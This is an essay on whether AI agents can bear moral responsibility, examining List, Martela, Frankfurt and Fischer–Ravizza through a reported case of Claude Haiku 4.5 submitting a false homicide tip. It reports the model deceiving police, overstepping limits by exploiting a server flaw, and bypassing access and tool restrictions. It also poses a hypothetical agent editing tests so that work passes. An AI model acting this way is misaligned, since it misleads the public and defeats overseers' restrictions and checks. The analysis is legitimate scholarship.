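# Moral responsibility for AI actions under compatibilist and libertarian views of agency

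## The question and the concepts it needs

To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed the moral responsibility of adult humans, and much of the discussion concerns free will, in particular whether a person can deserve blame for a choice whose causes reach back before that person's birth. Some now apply theories developed for humans to AI agents. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a task through many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser. When an agent does harm, the agent, the company that trained it, whoever gave it the task, several of these or nobody might be to blame. The answer depends partly on how such systems work, which engineers disagree about, and partly on what responsibility requires, which philosophers disagree about at least as much.

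### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, although it had nothing to report. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reproduces part of the text the model entered, including the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

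The police did not notice the submission until Anthropic told them about it on October 7, eleven and a half weeks after the event, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. They then searched the site's records and found the submission, which had been labeled as spam and had gone no further.

Two days later the company published its own account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the incidents into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-reading tool. Anthropic considered all of this much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it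 had reported on July 30 and September 9, and put the real-world impact at "minimal". Most of the cases, it said, were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. (The Philadelphia tip looks like a poor example of that. No published detail suggests that a restriction stood in the way, and the model may simply have carried out a made-up exercise on a form that happened to be live.)

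In a statement carried by Fortune, the police department spoke of "real victims, grieving families" and told technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives (Rosenberg, 2026, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*). After the wider set of incidents, the Trump administration warned AI companies to secure their systems (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*). Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

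All the demands in these statements are on companies, and nobody asks the model to apologise. Yet Anthropic calls what it wants to reduce "misbehavior", a word people use more readily for children than for faulty machines. The word leaves open whether the model malfunctioned or did something wrong.

### Causing, being liable, being to blame

The model caused the tip in the sense that no tip would have gone in without its output. This makes the model causally responsible, but that standard is easy to meet. Even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. The people who wrote the assignment and connected the model to the live web were also causes, and whoever designed a tip form that accepts anonymous entries was a more remote one.

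Legal responsibility is liability under some body of law. Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence when one knows one has none. A person who typed the same sentences for fun would plausibly have committed this misdemeanour. But only a person can commit it, and a language model is not a person in law. Anthropic is a legal person because it is a corporation, but it is hard to see who there *knew*, on July 18, that anyone or anything was pretending to have seen a suspect. Conversely, someone can be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, the keeper of a wild animal may have to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was.

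Moral responsibility, unlike either of these, concerns whether blame is appropriate. A person can be morally responsible for a bad act even if no court could do anything about it. Nor does moral responsibility depend only on how much harm the act causes. The Philadelphia tip ended up in a spam folder, but a person who sent it would still have done something shabby, because intending to mislead a murder inquiry is bad even if the attempt fails.

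All of this concerns acts already done. People also use "responsible" for duties to come, as when they call a lifeguard responsible for the swimmers. The police statement is mainly about duties of this kind, since it sets out what companies must do from now on. Anthropic can have a duty to take such precautions even if nobody there was to blame for July 18, much as a parent has to clean up after a toddler without having done anything wrong. The sentence "developers are responsible for their models" can have either meaning, and much of the disagreement about AI and responsibility probably comes from people using the word in different senses.

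### Four positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single possible future. If it is true, the state of the universe a million years ago, together with the laws, settled what every person would do today. Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) develops this idea into what philosophers call the consequence argument. The argument is that nobody has any say over the remote past or the laws of nature, and if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of both, so nobody has any say over our acts either.

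Compatibilism is the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists reject at least one step of the argument against this view, and they usually also claim that responsibility depends on the kind of cause an act has. On this account, an act that comes from a person's own deliberation differs from one that comes from a shove or a seizure, even if all three have causes stretching back to the beginning of time.

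Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, is the view that free will exists and requires that some choices are not determined. Libertarians accept the consequence argument or something like it, and conclude that since people act freely, at least some human choices must be undetermined.

Responsibility scepticism is the view that nobody, human or machine, deserves blame in the basic sense explained below. Some sceptics argue from determinism. Others think that chance would not make anyone blameworthy either, because a choice that comes out one way by chance is no more the chooser's doing than a choice that had to come out that way.

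David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about free will in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of professional philosophers working in English. About 59% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% "no free will", with the rest giving other answers. The 11% figure is only a rough proxy for responsibility scepticism, because a philosopher can deny free will and still find some use for blame, or believe in free will and doubt that anyone deserves to suffer. A majority doesn't make a view true, but the numbers matter for AI because people very commonly dismiss the question of its responsibility on the grounds that a model "just does what its programming makes it do". If the objection is that the model's actions are caused, it would also excuse humans if determinism is true, and most philosophers don't think determinism excuses us. A compatibilist therefore needs some other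 reason to excuse the model.

### What blame involves

The "basic sense" of desert comes from the sceptic Derk Pereboom. Someone deserves blame in this sense simply for having acted as they did, whether or not the blame does any good. Other reasons for blaming people depend on results, such as deterring others or improving the offender's behaviour. Anthropic's decision to retrain its models doesn't require any claim about desert, since a company might retrain a model only to make it work properly.

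Responsibility may also be more than one thing. Gary Watson argued in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that calling an act someone's own, in a way that reflects on them, is different from holding them to account for it. David Shoemaker, in a 2011 article and then in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), divided the territory in three:

- **Attributability**: the act expresses the agent's character. The fitting response is something like admiration or disdain.
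- **Answerability**: the agent can be asked to justify the act. "Why did you do that?" is a sensible question, and it calls for the agent's reasons and not only for a list of causes.
- **Accountability**: the agent may be blamed or sanctioned for the act. Resentment and indignation belong here; philosophers call them, along with gratitude and the like, reactive attitudes.

Shoemaker's evidence came largely from people at the edges of ordinary responsibility, such as people with psychopathy or dementia, who seem to qualify in one sense and fall short in another. AI agents could be a further case of this kind. For attributability, the "persistence" that Anthropic describes across many incidents is a fairly stable disposition of the model, which is at least the beginning of a character. It may be no more than that, since glass is also disposed to break and we don't think less of it for breaking.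 For answerability, one can ask a language model why it sent the tip and get a fluent reply, but the reply may not give the actual reason. Even someone who granted the model both attributability and answerability could still find it absurd to resent the model.

So the question "is the model responsible?" may have no single answer, and it helps to identify which of the three senses of responsibility an argument uses. Most of the disagreement is about accountability.

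### How a language-model agent comes to act

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the quantity −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that followed. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including a witness statement, but has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest. In the next stage, training by reward, the model answers questions or attempts whole tasks, human raters or automatic graders score the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers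 may also write principles for the model to follow, but these affect its behaviour only through training or as text in its input. A programmer could not find out why the form went in by looking up a line of code.

The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model receives a prompt, which contains its instructions and the material to work on, and computes a score *z*ᵢ for every possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. It then uses a pseudo-random number to draw one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. (Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic procedure, so the same starting number gives the same draw, apart from small hardware variations.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes it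 as a "hybrid reasoning" model, meaning one that can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and as particularly effective at coding and operating a computer. Tools make such a model an agent. Some of the tokens it produces form a command, such as an instruction to type a sentence into a box or click a button. An ordinary program carries out the command and feeds the result back as further input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The false tip consisted of a few short strings that browser software executed. That description doesn't by itself settle any question about agency or responsibility, since a human lie can also be described as movements of the tongue.

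### Control and knowledge

Most theories put two conditions on blame, and both go back to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that the act was up to the agent in the relevant way. The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what it was doing and why that was wrong. Someone who fails a condition on one occasion has an excuse for that act, as a driver does when the brakes fail without warning. An exemption is broader and applies to agents, such as infants, who lack the capacities that blame presupposes.

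Nothing forced the model to produce this particular tip. The assignment let the model decide what to do on the page, and another run might well have produced something harmless. Compatibilists and libertarians would dispute whether that amounts to the right kind of control. It is less clear whether the model knew what it was doing. Its claim to "recall" seeing somebody was false, and its training data surely contained plenty about what police tip lines are for. But the instruction to make up example tasks gave the model reason to treat the page as practice material, and nobody has published evidence on whether it registered the form as real. If it did not, that might excuse the model, though only if a model is the kind of thing that can need an excuse.

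The humans also fail the conditions if we apply them only to the tip. No employee chose to send it, and apparently none knew about it when it went in. But ignorance excuses people only when they are not at fault for it. Drunk drivers often have little control when they crash, and we blame them by tracing the crash back to their decision to drink and drive. Here the earlier decision was to give a model an open-ended assignment on the live web, with nothing to stop it from submitting forms. How bad that decision was depends on what the staff could have foreseen. July 18 came before both of the earlier reports that Anthropic mentions, although the company may have known more than it had published. A team that ran the same test in November, after three public reports, would have a much weaker excuse.

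Whether the model is responsible and whether the humans are responsible are separate questions, because blame among people is not a fixed quantity to be divided up. If a shop manager carelessly hires a known thief who then robs a customer, the thief is fully to blame for the robbery, and the manager is still to blame for the hiring. Showing that a model cannot be blamed also does not show that an engineer can be, since the engineer has to meet the conditions for blame independently. It might turn out that nobody meets them, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. An answer to one question can be evidence about the other, for instance by showing how predictable the system was, but does not settle the other.

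## The view that AI agents can have free will in the compatibilist sense

If an AI agent is not excused merely because its actions have causes, it might even have free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that an AI system could have free will in the same sense as a person. His paper sets out a test that does not rule out machines running deterministic code, though he does not say that any present system has free will.

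### Three conditions and a test

List's definition of free will sets three conditions. First, the entity must be an intentional agent, which means that it acts towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. Second, it must have alternative possibilities, or more than one course of action that it could take. Third, it must have causal control, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List wants the definition to capture what a judge needs to know about a defendant, which does not include whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or had control over everything that formed their character.

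To test whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". Taking this stance means assuming that the system has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. One could also take the physical stance and work from the positions of the system's particles, but nobody predicts a friend's everyday behaviour that way. If the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it does, List sees this as good reason to say that it has free will.

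List disagrees with Dennett about what makes something an agent. Dennett held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance is *by definition* an intentional system, which makes agency seem to depend on the observer. For List, the success of intentional explanations is only evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. They also disagree about alternative possibilities. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett discussed Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when the Church asked him to recant, and Dennett took this to be a free act all the same. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

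People dispute whether language models have beliefs and goals. A model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, and critics call such systems "stochastic parrots", which only produce text that fits the statistics of their training data. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that training a model to predict text may well produce internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that language models represent where places are and when events happened, and that single artificial neurons track some of these coordinates. That is decent evidence of something like beliefs about geography and history. It is much less relevant to whether a model has goals, which an explanation of the Philadelphia tip would also need. Philosophers who think that agency requires consciousness,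 or commitments of one's own, would not accept any of this as agency.

Causal control has a more exact definition. A mental state is what List calls a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had it in other, similar circumstances, it would perform the action there too.

When someone votes yes in a committee by raising an arm, the intention to vote yes explains the movement better than the exact pattern of firing neurons does. Without the intention, the arm would have stayed down, and with it, the arm would still have gone up if the room had been slightly warmer. Without that exact neural pattern, a slightly different one would probably have carried the same intention and raised the arm.

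For an AI agent, the question is whether a state such as "it aims to complete the example task" is ever the best explanation of an action, or whether the best explanation is always a long list of activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). This is easier to study in machines than in people, because engineers can alter a model's activations and run it again from the same starting point. They can therefore test both counterfactuals fairly directly, but nobody has published such a test for the Philadelphia tip.

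### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

The ability to do otherwise looks like the hardest condition for a computer to meet. Many compatibilists read "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to", which can be true in a deterministic world. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) rejects this reading as too weak. Someone with an obsession so deep that they cannot even try to act differently would still meet the condition, because it may be true that they would succeed if they tried. List instead requires that doing something else be possible outright for the agent.

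His solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the world. A physicist describes a person by the state of every particle, which is a microstate. A psychologist describes the same person by their beliefs, desires and surroundings, which make up a macrostate. A microstate fixes the macrostate, but many different microstates fit the same macrostate.

For example, a system might exist for two moments and start in microstate *a*₁ or *a*₂. The laws always take *a*₁ to *b* and *a*₂ to *c*, so the system is deterministic. A coarser description might count both *a*₁ and *a*₂ as macrostate *A*, *b* as *B*, and *c* as *C*. Macrostate *A* can then lead to either *B* or *C*, and *A* does not determine which.

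List defines determinism in terms of histories, each of which assigns a state to every time. Ω is the set of histories that the laws allow. Determinism holds if any two histories in Ω that agree up to some time *t* agree at all times. In the example, Ω contains (*a*₁, *b*) and (*a*₂, *c*), which differ from the start, so determinism holds. A function σ maps each microstate to its macrostate, which turns the two histories into (*A*, *B*) and (*A*, *C*). These agree at the first moment but differ at the second, so determinism fails at the macro level. List calls an action "agentially possible" at *t* if it happens in at least one macro-history that matches the actual one up to *t*. Both *B* and *C* are therefore agentially possible at the first moment.

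The result depends on which differences the coarse description leaves out. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ had both led to *b*, then *A* would have led only to *B*, and the system would have been deterministic at both levels. List uses our best theory of agents to decide which differences to leave out. List (2023) points out in *Agential possibilities* that such theories presuppose that agents have options. To explain why somebody voted for one party rather than another, we assume that they had both options, considered them somehow, and picked one based on their goals. People ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping. If the best answer mentions what the car was trying to do, we are already assuming that the car had a choice.

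When a language model's prompt, weights and random seed (the starting number for the draw of tokens) together determine its reply, they make up its microstate. The macrostate is what an intentional explanation would mention, such as the model's belief that it has an example task to perform and a tip form in front of it. With one seed the model might enter an invented sighting, and with another it might only describe the page. If both seeds are compatible with the same beliefs and goal, then on List's account both actions were open to the model.

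This can make the model's freedom look like a matter of chance. In *The naturalistic case for free will part 3*, List (2019) answers the same worry about people by saying that having several options is different from picking among them at random, and that free will also requires agency and control. That seems fair for people who choose for reasons, but it helps the model only to the extent that its beliefs and goals explain which option it took. If nothing in them favoured inventing a sighting over describing the page, then the seed explains the tip, and citing the model's intentions adds very little.

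The argument does not require a random seed either. Engineers can set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most likely token, as Porter (2024) did in *Moral Agency in Silico* to look for compatibilist free will in a fully deterministic system. Such a model could still have alternatives in List's sense if two differently worded prompts gave it the same beliefs and goals but led to different actions. However, if a model already intended to fill in the form but did so after only one of the two phrasings, its intention would not control its action. To have both alternatives and control, an agent must have its options open while it is weighing them and then reliably do what it has decided. Finding out whether current agents are like that takes experiments with more than one run.

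### Real alternatives or ignorance

Critics have mostly not disputed the mathematics of List's two-level model. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, call the model formally consistent but object to what he concludes from it. The natural objection is that *A* leaves *B* and *C* open only because it omits information. The system was in *a*₁ or *a*₂ all along. If it was in *a*₁, it was going to reach *B*, and anyone who thought *C* was still possible didn't know enough.

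*No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, makes the point with a video game. A player in game state *A* thinks that two later states are within reach. But the particular string of code the game is running leads to only one of them, and a player who learned this would rightly conclude that there was no genuine alternative. The example fits a seeded model almost exactly, since an engineer who has the prompt, the weights and the seed can rerun the model and get the same false tip each time. The article also denies that List has found a new way past the consequence argument. If the whole past and the laws are held fixed, only one future is possible at any level, because the physical facts determine the psychological ones. List can get a second future only by letting the past or the laws vary, which earlier compatibilists had already proposed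 and tried to defend.

List replies that indeterminism at the level of agents means only that an agent's macrostate does not determine what the agent does next. The microstate does determine it, but the example assumed that from the start. He also sees no reason to treat the lowest level as decisive. There may not even be a lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have described a hypothetical but coherent world in which an endless series of levels alternates between determinism and indeterminism. Everyday speech also partly supports his view. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is asking about the murderer's capacities as an agent, and would be baffled by an answer about the full physical history of the world.

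"Could have done otherwise" probably has two senses, and the model could have left the form alone in one sense but not in the other. Whether the model is responsible depends on which sense blame requires. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, gives a case that is more damaging to List's account. Charlie and Dadi each kill a rival scientist after the same thoughts and doubts. They differ only in that several physical states could have realised each of Charlie's states of mind, while only one could have realised each of Dadi's. List's account implies that Charlie could have done otherwise and Dadi could not, yet it is very hard to believe that this excuses Dadi.

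One can build the same case out of software. Two copies of an agent reach the same false tip by the same written reasoning, but only one of them was in a state of belief and purpose that another seed could have turned into a different action. If either copy deserved blame, surely both would. List could reply that he has a theory of free will and not a theory of blame. But he also holds that free will is necessary for responsibility, so the case still counts against him. (Libertarians, who want the choice to be undetermined at the physical level as well, will be unhappy with his alternatives for a different reason.)

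List says that a deterministic psychology would refute his view. In such a psychology, an agent's state of mind and circumstances would always settle what it did. Predictability alone would not be enough. For example, List's friends know that he never orders alcohol in restaurants, but he could still order a beer. He thinks a deterministic psychology is unlikely in people, since genes, upbringing and the like seem only to shift the probabilities of what we do. It is more likely in AI, because developers want a model's behaviour to follow from its goals and instructions as closely as possible. If they fully succeeded, the system would have excellent causal control but no alternatives, so it would not have free will by List's definition.

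### Chess computers and thermostats

List argues that we should ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation. This rules out thermostats and chess programs, which would seem to have free will if choosing the best of several options were enough. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to switch on the heating, but a mechanical account leaves nothing out. A chess program scores each legal move with a function that encodes its goal, then plays the one with the highest score. List thinks it is enough to say that a fixed rule takes each position to the next.

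It is easy to deny that a thermostat has free will, but harder to deny that a chess computer does. A chess program can be described as a rule that takes each position to the next, but for a strong program nobody could write that rule out as a table or use it during a game. An opponent does better to ask what the program is trying to do with its rook. List partly concedes this in a footnote, where he notes that a rule defined through the program's objective function may still involve choosing. A language model can likewise be described as a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities. If the existence of such a description is enough to deny free will to the chess computer, it is also enough to deny it to the language model.

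List replies that some AI systems may be so complex that nobody can in practice explain them without mentioning goals. This is plausible for current agents, but it seems to make free will depend on how good people are at explaining things. A model could then lose its free will without changing, because people had developed better tools for examining its internals. List would presumably respond that such tools would only show that the model never had free will, since he treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency. This is consistent, but it means that any verdict on today's systems is provisional. He also allows that free will comes in degrees, so there need not be a sharp line between a chess program and an agent that works for days on an open-ended task.

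List thinks an AI system can have free will even if, like most, it acts only when somebody prompts it. It can have free will while it is making choices and be dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. Some systems could also stay active for very long periods. His example is a military drone that watches a coastline for months and has to respond to threats that nobody defined in advance.

### Martela's stronger claim

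Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, uses the same three conditions to argue that present agents built on language models have "functional free will", a conclusion List had held back from. His paper appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025, and Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract. His first case, Voyager, is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It combines a language model with memory, planning and execution, and it sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics to what happens in the game. His second, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. In both cases, he says, the only viable explanation of the behaviour is that the system has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

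Calling an explanation by goals the "only viable" one is too strong for Voyager. Its designers wrote much of the machinery that produces its goals. A program repeatedly prompts the language model to propose a next task suited to the agent's situation, and saves code that has worked so it can be reused. Somebody who knows this can explain much of Voyager's search for iron without assuming that it wants iron. The explanation by goals is still quicker and probably better at predicting what Voyager will do next, which supports Martela's view under List's test. The drone example provides no evidence about existing systems, because Martela decides how the drone behaves.

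Martela uses "functional" to mean that we judge free will from the outside, by asking whether we have to assume it to understand and predict what the system does. He contrasts this with "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes, and he does not claim that machines have it. List would drop the word "functional" and just call it free will, because he thinks the label suggests a lesser kind. In his view, free will is a feature of agents and is not a physical phenomenon, in people or in anything else.

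*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues instead for a sharper division. It treats List's conditions as necessary but insufficient, and separates "functional autonomy" from a strong free will that requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values. This distinction has some merit even if List is right about the word "physical". An agent that finds its own means to a goal its developers trained into it may be making choices, but over a narrower range than most adults do.

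The university's press release, which Neuroscience News carried, adds that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". At most, the argument supports including the agent among those who may be to blame, without excluding the developer. Martela himself says in the release that free will is not sufficient for responsibility.

List agrees that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires moral cognition, the capacity to think about one's actions in moral terms. Free will in his sense is a descriptive matter, and great apes plausibly have it, but we do not hold them morally responsible because they largely lack moral cognition. So even if Claude Haiku 4.5 freely chose to send the tip, it would be to blame only if it could understand why one should not lie to a murder inquiry. Most compatibilists would also require reasons-responsiveness,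 the capacity to recognise such a reason and act differently because of it.

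## Reasons-responsiveness and whether language models meet it

List's account makes free will depend on whether an agent had alternatives. Many compatibilists think that responsibility depends instead on how the agent came to act. On their view, Claude Haiku 4.5 could be a candidate for blame even if it had no alternative to sending the false tip, and having alternatives would not be enough to make it blameworthy. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this kind, in which an agent's responsibility depends on whether its behaviour would change if the reasons for acting changed. Researchers can partly test this in a language model, and several have run relevant experiments, mostly for purposes other than studying blame.

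### Frankfurt's argument

Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his main example, Black wants Jones to perform some action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will use a threat, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain to make him do it. Jones then decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black's plan had no effect on what Jones did, so it is hard to see why it should excuse him.

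David Widerker and others replied by asking how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, an opponent of compatibilism will deny that Jones was responsible. If the sign is unreliable, Jones could still have decided the other way. Philosophers have since built more elaborate cases to avoid this problem, and they disagree about whether any of them works. The dispute matters less to compatibilists, since they don't think a reliable sign rules out responsibility.

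The case is easy to build with a language model. Control software could run a copy of the model one step ahead, with the same prompt and random seed, to predict exactly what the model will do. If the copy left the police form blank, the software would insert a false tip. If the copy writes the false tip unaided, the software does nothing, although the form would have contained a false tip either way. Because the software does nothing on that run, its presence doesn't change whether the model is responsible.

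### Guidance control

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by Fischer and Ravizza, accepts Frankfurt's conclusion and describes the kind of control that Jones still had. A learner driver who turns right is steering the car, even if the instructor has dual controls and would have turned it right if the learner hadn't. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they think responsibility requires no stronger kind. It requires that the mechanism producing the action be the agent's own, which depends on the agent's history, and that it be moderately reasons-responsive. A mechanism is a process that leads to action, such as ordinary deliberation, habit or an irresistible urge.

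To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and consider what it would do in situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently. Black's equipment was idle, so it is not part of Jones's mechanism and is absent from these imagined situations. Jones can therefore be responsive to reasons even though he had no alternative at the time.

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza require it to be regular. The reasons an agent recognises must form a pattern that other people can understand, with some basis in reality, and must include some moral reasons. A football fan who would count a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay at home, but not a price of $2,000, recognises one reason but doesn't seem to understand it. Someone who weighs prices and prison sentences sensibly, but never sees other people's suffering as a reason for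 anything, recognises a regular pattern of reasons that includes no moral ones.

Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises, and its threshold is much lower. It requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

The thresholds differ because of weakness of will. People who do what they know they should not do are the standard examples of people who deserve blame. If responsibility required them to act on such reasons reliably, their unreliability would excuse them. Fischer and Ravizza also argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can act on one sufficient reason has the general ability to act on others, and when it does not, it has failed to use that ability. The football fan shows that recognition does not generalise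 in this way.

Reacting to a reason in one possible case may not be enough for responsibility, though. Alfred Mele imagined a man with such severe agoraphobia that he would leave his house only if it caught fire, so he misses his daughter's wedding next door. He can react to a reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing it. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that a fire would set off a different mechanism, such as panic. That may be right, but then a lot depends on how one tells mechanisms apart, which is already hard for people and harder for language models.

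Ville Kokko (2025), in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, treats reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree instead of using these thresholds. An agent is more reasons-responsive the more appropriately it reacts to the right reasons. For Kokko, these are the reasons that take all of the agent's interests into account. An addict's craving overrides her reasons and so limits her choice, whereas a firm conviction is a person's own judgement of what is best overall. This account easily accommodates the agoraphobe's case, but it gives no cut-off below which an agent is exempt from blame.

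Kokko also objects that if free choices must be undetermined at the level of psychology, as List holds, an agent who sees that one option is clearly better might still take the worse one for no reason. Kokko would leave the set of options open but have a deterministic "choice function" pick the best one. A model whose goals and instructions always settled what it did would have no free will on List's view, but on Kokko's view this could make it freer, provided that it was weighing the right reasons.

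### A worked example

In an invented example, a coding agent has to get a program to pass its tests. It could do so by editing the tests, but its instructions forbid this. Researchers prepare ten versions of the task, each with a different reason not to edit the tests. In one version the tests catch dosage errors in hospital software, in another a colleague will take the blame for the fault, and in another the user has asked for an honest result. The agent recognises the reason in nine versions. In six of those it leaves the tests alone because of the reason, and in three it edits them anyway.

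The agent easily passes the threshold for reactivity, since one case would have been enough. Its three lapses are the clearest candidates for blame, not excuses, because the agent recognised a reason against what it was doing and has a mechanism that can act on such reasons. In the version where it recognised no such reason, ignorance might excuse it.

An agent that recognises nine reasons out of ten may still fail the receptivity condition, because the theory requires the reasons it recognises to form a pattern that makes sense. The pattern would make sense if the agent missed only the weakest reason. It would not make sense if the agent noticed a user's formatting preference but missed dosage errors, as with the football fan. An agent that recognised reasons only when they affected its own score would fail the requirement to recognise moral reasons.

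Now suppose that the researchers reword all ten versions and leave the reasons as they were, for instance by replacing "do not edit the tests" with "leave the tests as they are". The agent again refrains in six versions, but only three of these are among the six from before. An agent that refrained at random 60% of the time would, on average, repeat itself in 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 versions. So although the score is the same, nothing in the agent's record now suggests that the reasons are what stops it. If its recognition of reasons also shifts with the wording, it fails on receptivity. Even its pass on reactivity is in doubt, because that takes at least one case of refraining *for* the reason, and the wording might explain all six. (Ten versions are too few to be sure, and the researchers would have to repeat the original wording to see how much the agent varies on its own.)

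### Moral judgements that change with the wording

Several groups have run tests like this on models' moral judgements, though they mostly tested what models advise, not what they do. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) began by comparing models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas between self-interest and the greater good. In dilemmas between moral rules and the best overall outcome, they were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. This preference for inaction, called omission bias, is not obviously a failure to recognise reasons, since many ethicists also think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

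In the second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found a bias that is harder to defend. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question affected the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. A model with this bias might answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and "no" again to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?". People did not show the bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", even though a label is no reason for or against a judgement.

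Some changes of verdict are noise, since models often give different answers to the same question. To separate this noise from the effects of changing a case, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decide who was at fault in the original posts and in altered versions. The same model gave different verdicts on the same unaltered post in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

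The result for trivial edits counts in favour of receptivity. How strongly the result for changes in point of view counts against it depends on whether point of view is really irrelevant to the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But someone who tells her own story and asks whether she was wrong shows some willingness to hear that she was, and a third-person version may lose this. Verdicts also changed more often in close calls. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. Lying to a murder inquiry is not a close call, so a model could be inconsistent on the Reddit posts and still recognise the reason against sending a false tip.

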